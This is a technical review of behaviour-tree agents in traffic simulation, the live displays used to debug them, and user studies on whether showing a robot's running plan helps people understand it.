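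Antakli, Kazimov and colleagues (*AJAN*, 2023) present AJAN, the "Accessible Java Agent Nucleus", as a general framework for programming agents, not specific to traffic. It runs as a web service, separate from any simulator. In CARJAN, CARLA moves the agents' bodies, AJAN stores what each agent knows and runs its behaviour tree, and the two exchange messages.

### Facts and queries

AJAN stores an agent's knowledge in RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. RDF breaks knowledge into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. A pedestrian's knowledge might include these three (an invented example, with shortened names):

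```
:pedestrian1  :isCrossing  :street1 .
:zoneA        :liesOn      :street1 .
:car1         :isIn        :zoneA .
```

SPARQL is the standard language for querying such triples. The simplest kind of query, ASK, returns true or false:

```
ASK WHERE {
  :pedestrian1  :isCrossing  ?street .
  ?zone         :liesOn      ?street .
  ?car          :isIn        ?zone .
}
```

The words with question marks are variables. The query checks whether a car is in a zone on the street that the pedestrian is crossing, and it returns true because `street1`, `zoneA` and `car1` fit the pattern. The triples serve as the blackboard, but a query can follow connections between facts, while an ordinary blackboard only returns the value stored under a given name. In *HAIL*, Antakli and colleagues give this flexibility as a reason for using RDF.

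AJAN's trees, called SPARQL behaviour trees, have the usual control nodes. The difference lies in the leaves, which *Agent-based Web Supported Simulation of Human-robot Collaboration* (Antakli, Spieldenner and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. AJAN adds three main types:

| Leaf | What it does | Possible statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | runs an ASK query on the stored facts | Success, Failure |
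| Update | adds, changes or deletes facts | Success, Failure |
| Action | builds a message from the facts and sends it to another program | Success, Failure, Running |

AJAN's conditions are easier to inspect than leaves written in C++ or Python because each test is a short query. AJAN also stores the tree itself as RDF.

The queries still require care. The one above would also return true for a bicycle in the zone, because `?car` is only a variable name and doesn't restrict the match to cars. According to *graph://ask*, a page of Cefriel's software documentation, ASK returns true if the stored facts contain at least one match. It therefore returns false both when the zone is empty and when a car is there but the stored facts don't include it.

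### One decision from start to finish

In the system that Neis and colleagues describe, a decision passes through both programs:

1. In CARLA, a car drives into a zone that the designer of the scenario has marked.
2. The news reaches the pedestrian's agent in AJAN, and the agent's stored facts change.
3. The tree evaluates a condition. Its SPARQL query now finds a match, so the condition returns Success.
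4. The tree moves on to an action, and AJAN sends the corresponding command to CARLA, which moves the pedestrian.
5. When the movement is over, AJAN receives a report that the action is complete.

The last step depends on whether the action is synchronous or asynchronous. A synchronous action returns its result immediately in reply to the command, which suits anything that takes no noticeable time, such as changing a setting. Walking across a street takes several seconds, so it suits an asynchronous action. The leaf sends the command and returns Running, and the agent later receives a separate message that the walk has ended.

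In an earlier use of AJAN, Antakli and colleagues simulated workers and a robot fitting parts inside an aircraft wing. A separate program generated and queued the workers' movements. When the queue was empty, the program notified AJAN that the action was complete, and the worker idled until the next command. A new command could also clear the queue early, so a worker could respond to a change halfway through a movement. A simulated pedestrian needs the same ability to turn back in the middle of the road.

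Because of this division, the tree sets an asynchronous action's status from a report and cannot check that report against the street. If the message that a walk has ended gets lost and the designer has not added a time limit, the leaf stays at Running even though the pedestrian is standing on the far kerb.

An AJAN agent starts a behaviour tree when a message brings the event linked to that tree, rather than ticking its trees at regular intervals. Simulation designers can get close to regular ticks by sending updates constantly. In HAIL, the driving simulator sent data at every simulation step, and AJAN ran the pedestrian's tree each time. A critical event aborted the tree.

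Antakli and colleagues measured how long the exchange of messages takes in HAIL on a 2018 laptop. AJAN needed at most about 17 milliseconds to process incoming data and pass on movement commands, and up to 94 milliseconds more if it had to plan a route. A car at 10 m/s travels 1.1 m in the combined time. That is small compared with the 40 m at which the pedestrian in the crossing example turns back, but it could change the outcome of a near miss. CARJAN uses a different simulator, so its delays may differ.

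### The pedestrian who looks back

The main example in Neis and colleagues is a pedestrian who looks over their shoulder while crossing a road and turns back if a car approaches. This is nearly the same as the crossing example, with the look added. A viewer who saw only the street might find it odd that the pedestrian sets off, glances round and then retreats.

A marked zone is a cruder trigger than the arrival time in the crossing example. Suppose the zone begins 30 m from the pedestrian. A car entering it at 15 m/s would reach them in 2 seconds, and a car at 5 m/s in 6 seconds. If the condition tests only whether a car is in the zone, the pedestrian turns back in both cases, but under the 4-second rule they would keep walking in front of the slower car. A zone is, however, easy to draw on a map and easy for a viewer to check.

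The look over the shoulder is harder to interpret because a simulated pedestrian can learn about a car without looking. In HAIL, the simulator reported fixed points of interest only if they were in the pedestrian's field of view, but it sent vehicle positions with its other updates, without this filter. If an agent learns about cars this way, its glance is only an animation, though most viewers would assume that the pedestrian turns back because it looked and saw a car. To know whether the look contributes to the decision, someone watching CARJAN would have to find out which facts the condition tests and where those facts come from.

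In HAIL, a pedestrian changed their mind in the other direction, first taking a safe route because a car was coming, then cutting straight across the road once it had passed. The decision took more steps than in the crossing example. One part of the tree stored new information and adjusted the pedestrian's willingness to take risks, while another got possible routes from a planning program, each with a cost, and selected one to match that willingness. Routes that passed things of interest to the pedestrian had a lower cost. The tree then checked whether a neural network trained on recordings of human walkers was available for this type of street. If so, the network steered the pedestrian. Otherwise, a standard path planner did.

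A live display of that tree would have shown the change of route as it happened. To understand why the agent chose the new route, a viewer would also have needed the costs and the agent's current willingness to take risks, which are values rather than nodes.

### What LiveBehavior displays

LiveBehavior shows the running simulation beside the behaviour tree of one agent the user selects. Each node's colour shows whether it is inactive, executed, successful or failed. A console lists log messages as the agent acts. Neis and colleagues intend the combination to help users match what they see on the street to the part of the tree that produced it.

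"Executed" isn't one of the standard statuses. If it marks a node that is still at work, and if the colours are reset on every pass, LiveBehavior would show the crossing example like this:

| Node | Car 5 seconds away | Car 3.9 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| condition: a car arrives in under 4 seconds | failed | successful |
| action: return to kerb | inactive | executed |
| action: cross | executed | inactive |

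The pedestrian turns round when the colours change from the middle column to the right one. The test for a close car changes colour at the same moment, which makes it harder to miss even though it is on a different branch from "cross".

The display is probably most useful when an agent does something its designer didn't want. Suppose the pedestrian keeps walking as a car approaches. Watching the street doesn't show why, but the node colours can narrow down the cause, though not identify the exact mistake. If the condition is marked as failed, the designer should check the zone, the stored facts and the query. If the condition has succeeded but "return to kerb" has failed, the problem lies in the command or in how CARLA carried it out. If the condition is inactive, the ticks never reached it, and the order of the branches is the likely cause.

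The colours show only the latest state, and a user watching the street can easily miss a brief change. The console adds a history, since its log messages remain on the screen after the colours have changed. But LiveBehavior shows the selected agent's tree, so a user who wants to know why a pedestrian and a cyclist got in each other's way has to look at two trees, one after the other.

DFKI's general editor for AJAN agents has a similar display, which colours the borders of the nodes and keeps a log. The editor also has a debugging mode, which Hechehouche, Antakli and Klusch (2025) describe in *LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN*. The designer places a breakpoint node in the tree. When the agent reaches it, the tree pauses, and the designer can run it one step at a time and query the agent's stored facts. The colour shows that a condition's query found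 a match, but the designer has to inspect the facts to see which car it matched.

### Who can read the queries?

The glass-box argument holds only if somebody can read the agent's definition. Hechehouche and colleagues acknowledge that defining agents entirely in RDF and SPARQL is a significant challenge even for experts in these technologies. Full RDF identifiers are long and look like web addresses, and typing errors are common.

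Such an error can be hard to spot in a live display. If a designer writes `:zonA` instead of `:zoneA` in a condition, the query is still valid SPARQL, but it never finds a match. It therefore always returns false, and the node takes the colour for "failed", as it would if the zone were empty. The pedestrian then walks in front of cars, while the tree appears to show that the pedestrian checked the road and found it clear.

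The editor offers two ways around the difficulty. Templates hide a complex query behind a form with text fields and menus, and a chat interface uses a language model to turn instructions into trees. In a demonstration with coloured blocks, the user asks for the blue block to go on the purple one, or on the orange one if the purple one isn't clear. The system builds a tree with a condition and two alternatives. It can also translate a question such as "Is the purple block clear?" into a query and run it on the agent's facts.

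The form and the chat interface both make AJAN easier to use, but they also put a layer between the reader and the rule. A user who reads the form instead of the query has to trust that the two match, and the chat interface can misinterpret a request. Hechehouche and colleagues acknowledge that it may handle long or ambiguous questions poorly. When the interface can't determine which object or action a word refers to, it prompts the user to choose. They built it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. They conclude that the interface makes AJAN more accessible to non-experts, but they don't report testing it with any.

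### The comparison with SCENIC and OASIS

Neis and colleagues compare CARJAN with two other systems for creating traffic scenarios, SCENIC and OASIS. SCENIC is a programming language in which users describe a scenario and leave some details, such as a car's exact position, to chance. Neis and colleagues claim that CARJAN explains its agents' behaviour better because a behaviour tree is a glass-box model.

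This argument rests on the form of the model, and it is weaker against SCENIC than it may seem. A SCENIC scenario is also a program that anyone who knows the language can read, so it is open to inspection too. A better argument for CARJAN is that a viewer can see which part of the tree is active at a given moment without working it out from the code. That advantage comes from the display. A programmer could write a viewer for SCENIC that highlighted the current line, and a behaviour tree without LiveBehavior would lose much of its advantage over SCENIC.

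A tree is also a picture, not text, and it shows the alternatives side by side on one screen. This may suit people who don't program, once they have had the training that Iovino, Förster and colleagues thought necessary. Neis and colleagues don't test this in the CARJAN paper, which reports no user study and no measurement of how good the explanations are. LiveBehavior does not appear to have been evaluated since the conference.

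A fair test would keep the agents' behaviour the same and vary what people see. One group could see only the pedestrian on the street, a second could also see the log, and a third could see the log and the coloured tree. The researchers would ask everyone why the pedestrian turned back and what it would do if the car were slower. The second question is important because people can learn to point at the bright node without understanding the rule. Researchers have run user studies on comparable displays for other agents, but the claim that CARJAN explains decisions better is currently based on its design.

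## What do the node colours mean, and what can they hide?

LiveBehavior is one of many live displays for behaviour trees. Most of the others come from robotics and video games, where developers use them to find mistakes in an agent's behaviour. They all reduce a running program to a few colours or symbols, but the same colour can mean different things in different tools. Some tools also keep showing a node's result long after the node has stopped.

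### From the node to the screen

When a node changes status, a piece of code called a hook or logger records the change and the time. The program sends this record to a viewer, which recolours the node.

Nav2, a navigation system for mobile robots, follows these steps closely. It runs on ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software), and its trees use BehaviorTree.CPP, a C++ library by Michele Colledanchise and Davide Faconti. Nav2's logger has a function that runs whenever a node changes status. The function adds a record to a list, and the logger publishes the list for other programs to read. If the crossing example ran on this software, the pedestrian's turn would produce a record like this one (the values are invented):

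```
timestamp:        12.500
node_name:        cross
uid:              5
previous_status:  RUNNING
current_status:   IDLE
```

"Idle" is the library's word for Inactive. According to ROS's *BehaviorTreeStatusChange*, which defines this format, the timestamp is typically wall-clock time. This can confuse users of a traffic simulator, because the simulator may run faster or slower than real time. At half speed, two ticks 0.5 seconds apart in the simulation are one second apart in the log.

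A logger can also leave out changes to idle. ROS's basic logger for BehaviorTree.CPP has a switch for this, and Nav2 has a similar option, although Nav2 logs these changes by default. If they were left out, the record above would not exist, and a viewer that relied on the log would keep "cross" coloured as running after it had stopped. Both "cross" and "return to kerb" would then appear to be running while the pedestrian was only walking back.

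Viewers also differ in how they receive the records. BehaviorTree.CPP's companion program is Groot, and Nav2's *Groot Tutorials* pair the original Groot with version 3 of the library and its successor, Groot2, with version 4. ROS's *bt_zmq_publisher.cpp*, which sends data to the original Groot, saves every change and sends them in batches, by default at most 25 times a second. A change may wait about 40 milliseconds, but a later one doesn't replace it.

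The newer code, ROS's *groot2_publisher.cpp*, instead keeps a table with the latest status of each node. Groot2 requests a copy of the table to update the picture. If a node changes twice between two requests, the second status overwrites the first, which never appears in the picture. Groot2 can get the missing change from a separate recording, but only if someone has switched recording on.

The ROS snapshot code for py_trees, a Python library, collects the statuses during a tick and publishes them when the tick ends. A viewer that uses these snapshots therefore never shows a half-finished tick, in which the condition has already succeeded but "cross" is still marked as running.

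### The same colour in different tools

The tools roughly agree on which statuses matter, but they draw them differently. Py Trees' *Source code for py_trees.display*, the code for the library's text display, gives each status a symbol and a colour. Campus Rover's *Visualization of the behavior Tree*, from a robotics lab's notebook, uses only colour. The colours of the original Groot appear in GitHub's *New draft + figures for editing nodes*, a draft of Nav2's documentation.

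The two game tools are less alike in how much of the tree they show. CryEngine's *Modular Behavior Tree Debugging* describes an in-game view that lists only the active branches, with their line numbers in the file that defines the tree. Behavior Designer, Opsive's tool for the Unity game engine, colours the whole tree and adds symbols for results.

| Display | At work now | Succeeded | Failed | Not running | Do old results stay? |
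|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py Trees, text display | blue star | green check mark | red cross | no mark | no, but an interrupted node gets a yellow dash for one tick |
| Campus Rover | yellow | green | red | white if not run | not specified |
| BehaviorTree.CPP with Groot | orange | green | marked as a failure | idle | in Groot2's data, yes |
| CryEngine | on the list | not on the list | not on the list | not on the list | only in log files |
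| Opsive's Behavior Designer | green | check mark | cross | grey | yes |

Green is the colour most likely to mislead someone who switches tools. It marks success in three of these displays, but a running node in Behavior Designer. Stodt's *Behavior Editor Overview* describes a robot programming tool that also uses green for running nodes. That tool uses orange for the node the user has selected, whereas Groot uses it for the active node.

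Colour can also show a node's type rather than its status. When py_trees draws a tree as a graph, a Sequence is orange and a Fallback is cyan, whatever they last returned. In the AJAN editor, as Neis and colleagues describe it, actions are yellow and conditions are blue, whereas yellow in Campus Rover's viewer means that a node is running.

### Running now, or already run?

The earlier table for LiveBehavior is based on reading "executed" as "running now". Neis and colleagues don't define the label, and it could also mean that the node has run at some point. In that case, "cross" and "return to kerb" would both be labelled executed after the pedestrian turned back, although the pedestrian can only do one of them at a time. "Running now" is more likely, because every node that has succeeded or failed has also run, so there would be little reason for a separate "has run" label. Campus Rover's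 white is also ambiguous, since "not run" could refer to the latest tick or to the whole time since the program started.

Behavior Designer marks running tasks differently from finished ones. In Opsive's example, a Sequence writes a log message, waits, and writes another. During the wait, the waiting task is green, while the first log task has a check mark but is no longer green.

Groot2's data makes a similar distinction. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a control node usually resets its children to idle once it has finished with them, so a condition may hold its result for only an instant. If the table then listed the condition only as idle, Groot2 would rarely show that it had failed. The program therefore stores "idle, last result Failure" as a separate status, with similar statuses for nodes that succeeded or were still running when they stopped.

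But the stored result never expires. Suppose the pedestrian gets back to the kerb and "return to kerb" succeeds. The car drives past, the condition fails, and the pedestrian sets off again. "Return to kerb" now gets no ticks, so the table lists it as idle, but still shows its last result as Success. Someone who took that result as current would think the pedestrian had just returned to the kerb.

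The text display in py_trees normally avoids this by marking only the nodes that the latest tick reached. If a node was running on the previous tick but the latest tick doesn't reach it, the display shows a yellow dash next to it once. It needs the records of both ticks to do this. The example in the library's documentation supplies the current record twice, so a developer who copies it will never see the dash.

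### Four ticks of the crossing example

In the trace below, the pedestrian's tree ticks every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.1 seconds. The car travels at a steady 10 m/s, and the pedestrian starts to cross on the first tick.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Distance of the car | 50 m | 45 m | 40 m | 35 m |
| Arrival time | 5.0 s | 4.5 s | 4.0 s | 3.5 s |
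| Fallback (root) | Running | Running | Running | Running |
| Sequence | Failure | Failure | Failure | Running |
| condition: a car arrives in under 4 seconds | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| action: return to kerb | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Running |
| action: cross | Running | Running | Running | Inactive |

The condition fails on the third tick because 4.0 is not under 4. On the fourth tick, "return to kerb" starts and "cross" becomes inactive without having returned Success or Failure.

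The car comes within 4 seconds just after the third tick, but the tree doesn't test the condition again until the fourth. For almost half a second, the pedestrian keeps walking although a car is less than 4 seconds away. The display still shows the condition as failed, which was correct at the last test but is no longer true. With ten ticks a second, the pedestrian would have turned 0.4 seconds earlier.

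### Red does not mean a fault

Suppose a display uses red for Failure and green for Success. The condition and the Sequence are red on three of the four ticks, yet everything works as the designer intended. A red condition means "no", which here means that no car is close.

Green can then be the bad news. The condition turns green at the most dangerous moment in the trace, when the car is 3.5 seconds away. The designer could reverse the colours by putting the question the other way round:

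```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── condition: no car arrives in under 4 seconds
│   └── action:    cross
└── action:        return to kerb
```

The pedestrian moves the same way throughout these four ticks, but the condition is green for the first three and red for the fourth. A decorator that swaps Success and Failure produces another mismatch, since it is green when its child is red.

Red on an action is more often worth checking, though it may also be routine. The default tree in Nav2 has normal navigation on the left and error recovery on the right, so a failure on the left may only mean that the robot is about to recover.

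Opsive suggests looking for the first task whose result differs from what the user expected. This is better advice than looking for red, but it only works if the user knows what to expect, which in the trace means knowing the arrival time and the 4-second rule. A condition that always fails because of a typing error, like the misspelt zone in the CARJAN example, would show the same red as a working condition on the first three ticks and differ only on the fourth.

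### Inactive does not mean rejected

On the fourth tick, the Fallback ticked its left child, got Running and stopped. It did not test whether "cross" was still possible or compare crossing with going back, so the tick does not show that the pedestrian considered crossing and decided against it.

An action that receives a tick and fails is red, not grey. For example, "Return to kerb" would be red if it received a tick but a parked van blocked the way back.

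The same grey marks nodes that are inactive for different reasons. "Return to kerb" is grey on the first three ticks because the condition to its left failed and the Sequence stopped. "Cross" is grey on the fourth because a branch to its left was already running, so no test ruled out crossing. To tell the two cases apart, a viewer has to look at the parent and at the nodes to the left.

A grey node may also be one that can't run at all. In Behavior Designer, a developer can disable a task, which then appears darker than the others. Stodt's editor draws an inactive node in black and a disabled one in grey. If a developer switched off "return to kerb" during a test and forgot, a display that drew disabled and inactive nodes alike would look normal until a car came close.

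### A status can fall between two updates

Suppose the driver brakes after the fourth tick and slows to 7.5 m/s by the fifth. The car is then about 31 m, or 4.1 seconds, away, so the condition fails again and the pedestrian resumes crossing after "Return to kerb" has run for a single tick.

If the picture updates once a second, at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, it shows only the first, third and fifth ticks. All three look identical, with the condition red and "cross" running. On the street, the pedestrian has turned round and back again, and nothing in the tree seems to explain it.

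The risk is greater at ten ticks a second. A viewer that reads the current statuses twice a second shows only one tick in five, so it has an 80% chance of missing a status that lasts one tick. Reading them more often helps only up to a point, because people can't follow a node that changes colour ten times a second. When a graph changes too quickly to read, Opsive advises pausing the game just before the suspect task or temporarily simplifying the branch.

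The py_trees viewer receives an update whenever any node changes status, rather than at fixed intervals, according to ROS Index's *py_trees_ros_viewer repository*. It would therefore catch the fourth tick, although the change might be too brief for a person watching to notice.

### A parent's colour hides its children

The Fallback returns Running on all four ticks, so its colour doesn't change when the pedestrian turns round, the one event in the trace that needs explaining. For the root, "Running" means only that some branch is running.

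The Sequence's colour is ambiguous in another way. It turns red in both parts of its failure region, when no car is close and when a car is close but the pedestrian can't get back. A safety engineer should react to these two cases in opposite ways. Parallel nodes are even harder to interpret. If a Parallel succeeds once three of its five children do, its green could mean any of 16 combinations of successful children.

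py_trees prints one node in bold, the "tip", which is the deepest node that a tick reached before it turned back towards the root. In the trace, the tip is "cross" on the first three ticks and "return to kerb" on the fourth. A node can also have a short text message beside its symbol. If the programmer made the condition report the arrival time, the display would show "4.5 s" next to the red cross, and the reader could see how close the decision was.

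CryEngine's list of active branches also makes the running action easy to find. However, it leaves out everything that isn't running, so on the first three ticks it would contain "cross" but not the failed condition that let the tree reach that action.

### Large trees

Five nodes fit easily on a screen, but a tree for a whole drive through a city may not. The Groot2 code stores each node's number in 16 bits, enough for about 65,000 nodes, but a display becomes unreadable with far fewer.

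Most viewers handle large trees by hiding part of them. The viewer for py_trees lets users collapse subtrees, which its developers recommend for drawing attention to one area in a screenshot or bug report. The text display can replace each subtree that got no tick with three dots. Both methods make the previous problems worse. If users collapse the Sequence in the crossing example, they see a node that is red three times and then running, without the condition that explains the change. If they collapse the root, they see one node that never changes.

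Folding away inactive subtrees is safer for finding out what an agent is doing, but it hides the alternatives. A viewer who wants to know why a car didn't change lane needs to see the lane-change branch, which may be folded away.

The data can be as overwhelming as the nodes. The py_trees viewer can restrict the blackboard to values that the selected nodes use, and py_trees_ros' *Features* lists a text-based tool that streams only the values belonging to nodes on the latest tick's path. In the crossing example, selecting the condition would show only the car's distance and speed, if the tree kept them on the blackboard. Behavior Designer can show a value in the graph, next to the task's colour.

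### Recording and replay

A recording solves the problem of speed because a user can look at one tick for as long as they like. The py_trees viewer has a timeline for this. Its developers say that the final state of the tree often shows only "the mayhem that resulted" from a fault, not its cause. The user can rewind to an earlier state, even while the agent is running, and then return to the live view.

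Rewinding only works if the viewer collected the right data beforehand. By default, it gets an update only when a status changes, and no status changes between the first and third ticks of the trace. A recording with these settings would skip from the first tick to the fourth, so it would include the moment when the pedestrian turned but not the arrival times of 4.5 and 4.0 seconds that led up to it. The developers therefore advise switching on both the blackboard data and the periodic updates before anything goes wrong.

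Groot2's recording stores the time of each status change in microseconds, but holds at most 1,000 changes and discards the oldest when full. A tree that ticks ten times a second and makes ten changes per tick would fill it in ten seconds if Groot2 didn't collect the data in the meantime. For longer runs, BehaviorTree.CPP has a logger that writes the tree and all its status changes to a file, according to ROS's *t11_groot_howto.cpp*.

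CryEngine writes a plain-text history frame by frame, either for the character nearest the camera or for every character in separate files. This would help with the pedestrian and cyclist who get in each other's way, since a user could compare both agents at the same moment instead of switching between two live trees.

Users can also slow things down with breakpoints. In Groot2, a breakpoint stops the tree just before a chosen node runs and waits for the user to continue. In a traffic simulator, stopping the tree doesn't necessarily stop the traffic. If the user pauses the pedestrian's tree on the fourth tick and the simulator keeps going, the car arrives 3.5 seconds later. Behavior Designer's breakpoints pause Unity, so the rest of the game stops too.

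Groot2 also lets the user make a node return Success or Failure without running its own code. This is useful for testing a rare branch, for example by forcing the condition to succeed when there is no car. But the colour then shows the result the user chose instead of the result of the node's test, so anyone viewing the recording later needs to know that the result was forced.

After a run, a summary may be more useful than a replay. bt_tools, a collection of programs for behaviour trees in ROS, turns a log into pictures of how often each node ran and what it returned. For the four-tick trace, the pictures would show four calls to the condition, with three failures and one success. These totals leave out the order of events, so they can't show whether the success came first or last.

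The same tools calculate coverage, the percentage of nodes that ran at least once. After three ticks of the crossing example, coverage is 80%, because "return to kerb" has not run. A tester would know the scenario had not yet brought the car close enough. After the fourth tick, coverage is 100%, although the case in which "return to kerb" fails and the pedestrian walks on in front of the car has not occurred.

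## Do people understand an agent better when they see its plan running?

A developer who built a behaviour tree can usually work out what its colours mean, but someone seeing it for the first time has only the labels and highlighting to go on. The most direct evidence of what such people learn comes from *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), in which lay people saw a small robot with or without a live display of its plan. Those who saw the display described the robot much more accurately. However, the robot did not run a behaviour tree, and participants did not have to predict what it would do next.

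### A robot with six drives

The robot, called R5, is a cheap tracked vehicle that searches a space for people. It chooses actions using a prioritised reactive plan. The top level of this plan has six "drives", which are roughly goals. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, a condition that allows it to take control. A released drive starts a smaller plan of its own, which a higher-priority drive can interrupt.

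| Drive | What releases it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | its priority has risen far enough and an obstacle is near | shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | the motors draw too much current | stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | the robot is moving without scanning | scans for obstacles ahead |
| Detect Human | the robot senses heat near an obstacle, some distance from the last person it found | moves and flashes coloured lights so that the person will move too |
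| Emergency Avoid | infrared sensors detect something close | reverses and turns |
| Roam | the robot is not asleep | drives around |

A plan like this resembles a Fallback whose children are Sequences, each starting with a condition. In the crossing example, "return to kerb" would be a drive with a higher priority than "cross", and its releaser would test whether a car is less than 4 seconds away. The robot's planning software also borrows some ideas from behaviour trees. However, the priority of Sleep starts very low and rises until the robot sleeps, whereas the children of an ordinary Fallback keep their order.

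The display program, ABOD3, draws the plan as a tree and highlights its elements as they run. *Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019) describes a version in which an element glows more brightly the more often the planner has recently called it, then gradually dims. The glow shows activity rather than success or failure, so viewers did not have to work out that a condition marked red for failure can mean nothing is wrong.

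For the video experiment, Wortham and colleagues hid most of the plan and showed mainly the drives. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) explain why a designer might do this. A reactive plan may call its elements thousands of times a minute, and they expect non-specialists to prefer an overview. But a display of drives alone shows which goal is active, not which sensor reading triggered it. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (2021) describes a display that includes the triggers, with each behaviour drawn as a box containing sensor icons for its preconditions.

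### The two experiments

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of about five minutes in which the robot moved around a pen and met various objects and a researcher. One group saw only the robot, while the other also saw the ABOD3 display synchronised with the video. Wortham and colleagues had matched the groups as closely as they could, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers.

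Everyone then answered a questionnaire with four open questions: what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group an answer came from, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy. The question about stopping proved ambiguous, so Wortham and colleagues left it out, which made the highest possible score 6.

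The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, where 55 adult visitors watched the real robot. A large monitor stood at the front of the pen, and the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Visitors watched for at least three minutes before receiving the questionnaire.

| | Online, no display | Online, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
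|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Mean rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display group scored higher in both experiments, with p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 in person. If the display made no difference, a gap at least as large as the online one would arise by chance about once in 150 such experiments. The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments, which is large for a study of this kind, but its size is uncertain because the groups were small. A 95% confidence interval for the online gap, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 points.

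Nobody had explained the display to the participants, so these results suggest that people can learn something from a simplified plan without training. Iovino, Förster and colleagues, however, expected operators to need training before they could follow a behaviour tree.

Online, people who saw the display were nearly twice as likely to say the robot was thinking as those who didn't. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. They suggest that people assume moving around is easy and were surprised by how much planning it involved. The online result only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.050), and the in-person difference was small enough to be chance, so the finding needs repeating. The display had no significant effect on how intelligent people thought the robot was.

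### What viewers still got wrong

Even with the display, the average online score was only a little over half the maximum. Scores also varied more in the display group (a standard deviation of 2.08 against 1.42), so the display probably helped some people much more than others.

Many people in the display group still had a poor idea of what the robot was doing, including some with degrees in science or engineering. Graduates in these subjects guessed that it was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues think that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from objects in the scene and what they already know about robots.

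The Sleep drive is the clearest case of a highlight that viewers did not understand. ABOD3 highlighted it whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, yet only one online viewer of the display gave sleep as the reason for the stops. This was partly because many people thought the question referred to the short pauses in which the robot scans its surroundings. When the researchers reworded the question in Bristol to mention the lights going out, six people answered correctly, so at most six of the 27 who had seen the display understood this behaviour.

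### Limits of the Bath experiments

The in-person scores are hard to interpret because the maximum score is unclear. Wortham and colleagues put the reworded question back into the analysis but still give the score out of 6, although four questions worth two points each add up to 8. The average of 3.52 is 59% of 6 but only 44% of 8. The comparison between the two groups in Bristol still holds if both answered the same questions.

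Marking is another weakness. No second researcher checked the scores, and the marker could have told which group an answer came from if it repeated words from the display.

The groups may also have differed in other ways. Matching balances only the characteristics that researchers measure, and in Bristol the group depended on when someone visited. The 27 visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average than the 28 who did not, and more of them had a science or engineering degree (nine compared with five). Those who saw the display could also look up at the screen for answers while they filled in the questionnaire.

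A more basic problem is that the labels contain some of the answers. Anyone who reads "Detect Human" has a good idea of the robot's task, whether or not the words light up. No group saw a still picture of the plan without highlighting, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of watching the plan run. This matters for LiveBehavior because a printed behaviour tree has the same labels.

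The task was also very different from driving. Participants watched one slow robot in a pen and could give it their full attention. In a traffic simulation, the viewer has to follow the street as well as the tree.

### Spoken reports and augmented reality

A screen is not always practical, so *The Muttering Robot* (Wortham and Rogers, 2017) tested a robot that announced its behaviours aloud as it selected them. It found that this significantly improved people's understanding, to a degree comparable with the display. This suggests that people can benefit without seeing the structure of the plan. It doesn't show whether timing matters, because the speech and the display both presented each behaviour as it began.

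Rotsidis and colleagues moved the display to a phone. Their augmented reality app draws the robot's drives beside it in the camera's live picture, and users can tap a drive to see the smaller plan beneath it. They tested the app in a trial with 45 people. Their main hypothesis was that app users would form more accurate mental models of the robot.

Rotsidis and colleagues report ratings of how the robot seemed, which don't test this hypothesis. On five-point scales, app users rated the robot as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The other eight ratings showed no significant difference. They still conclude that users adjusted their mental models, but a person can find a robot friendlier without understanding its decisions any better. They also contradict themselves about which group had the app, naming Group 1 in their description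 of the method and Group 2 in their results. If the description of the method is right, the app made the robot seem less alive.

### Visible plans for robot arms

In *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots*, Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues (2017) used behaviour trees whose nodes changed colour as they ran. Five technically trained students built trees that made a robot arm move blocks. In interviews, they called the tree straightforward and easy to understand, and their comments suggested that the changing colours helped. But all five students saw the colours, so the study had no comparison without them, and it did not measure understanding.

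The students' mistakes are more informative than their praise. Some thought they had to teach the arm a separate "smart grasp" for each object of the same type, when one would have worked for all of them. Others expected an object to keep the same identification number each time the robot detected it. Paxton and colleagues concluded that most problems arose because users misunderstood what an operation would make the robot do. Colouring a node correctly to show its status does little to help someone who misunderstands what the node does.

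SHRIMP is a newer system that uses a language model to turn a typed request into a plan for a two-armed robot. The user can test the plan in simulation before the real robot carries it out. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to plan kitchen tasks, such as setting a table, with three versions of the system. One version hid the plan, another showed only its main steps, and the full version also showed the smaller steps, which users could edit and play through one at a time.

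On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot's transparency at 4.77 with the full version and 4.34 with the hidden-plan version (p = 0.026). They also felt more in control with the full version. The version with only the main steps did not differ significantly from either of the others on these two measures. Schroder and colleagues take this to mean that people must be able to work with the plan as well as see it. The evidence for this is thin, because neither measure showed a significant difference between the two versions with visible plans, which is where a gain from editing would appear.

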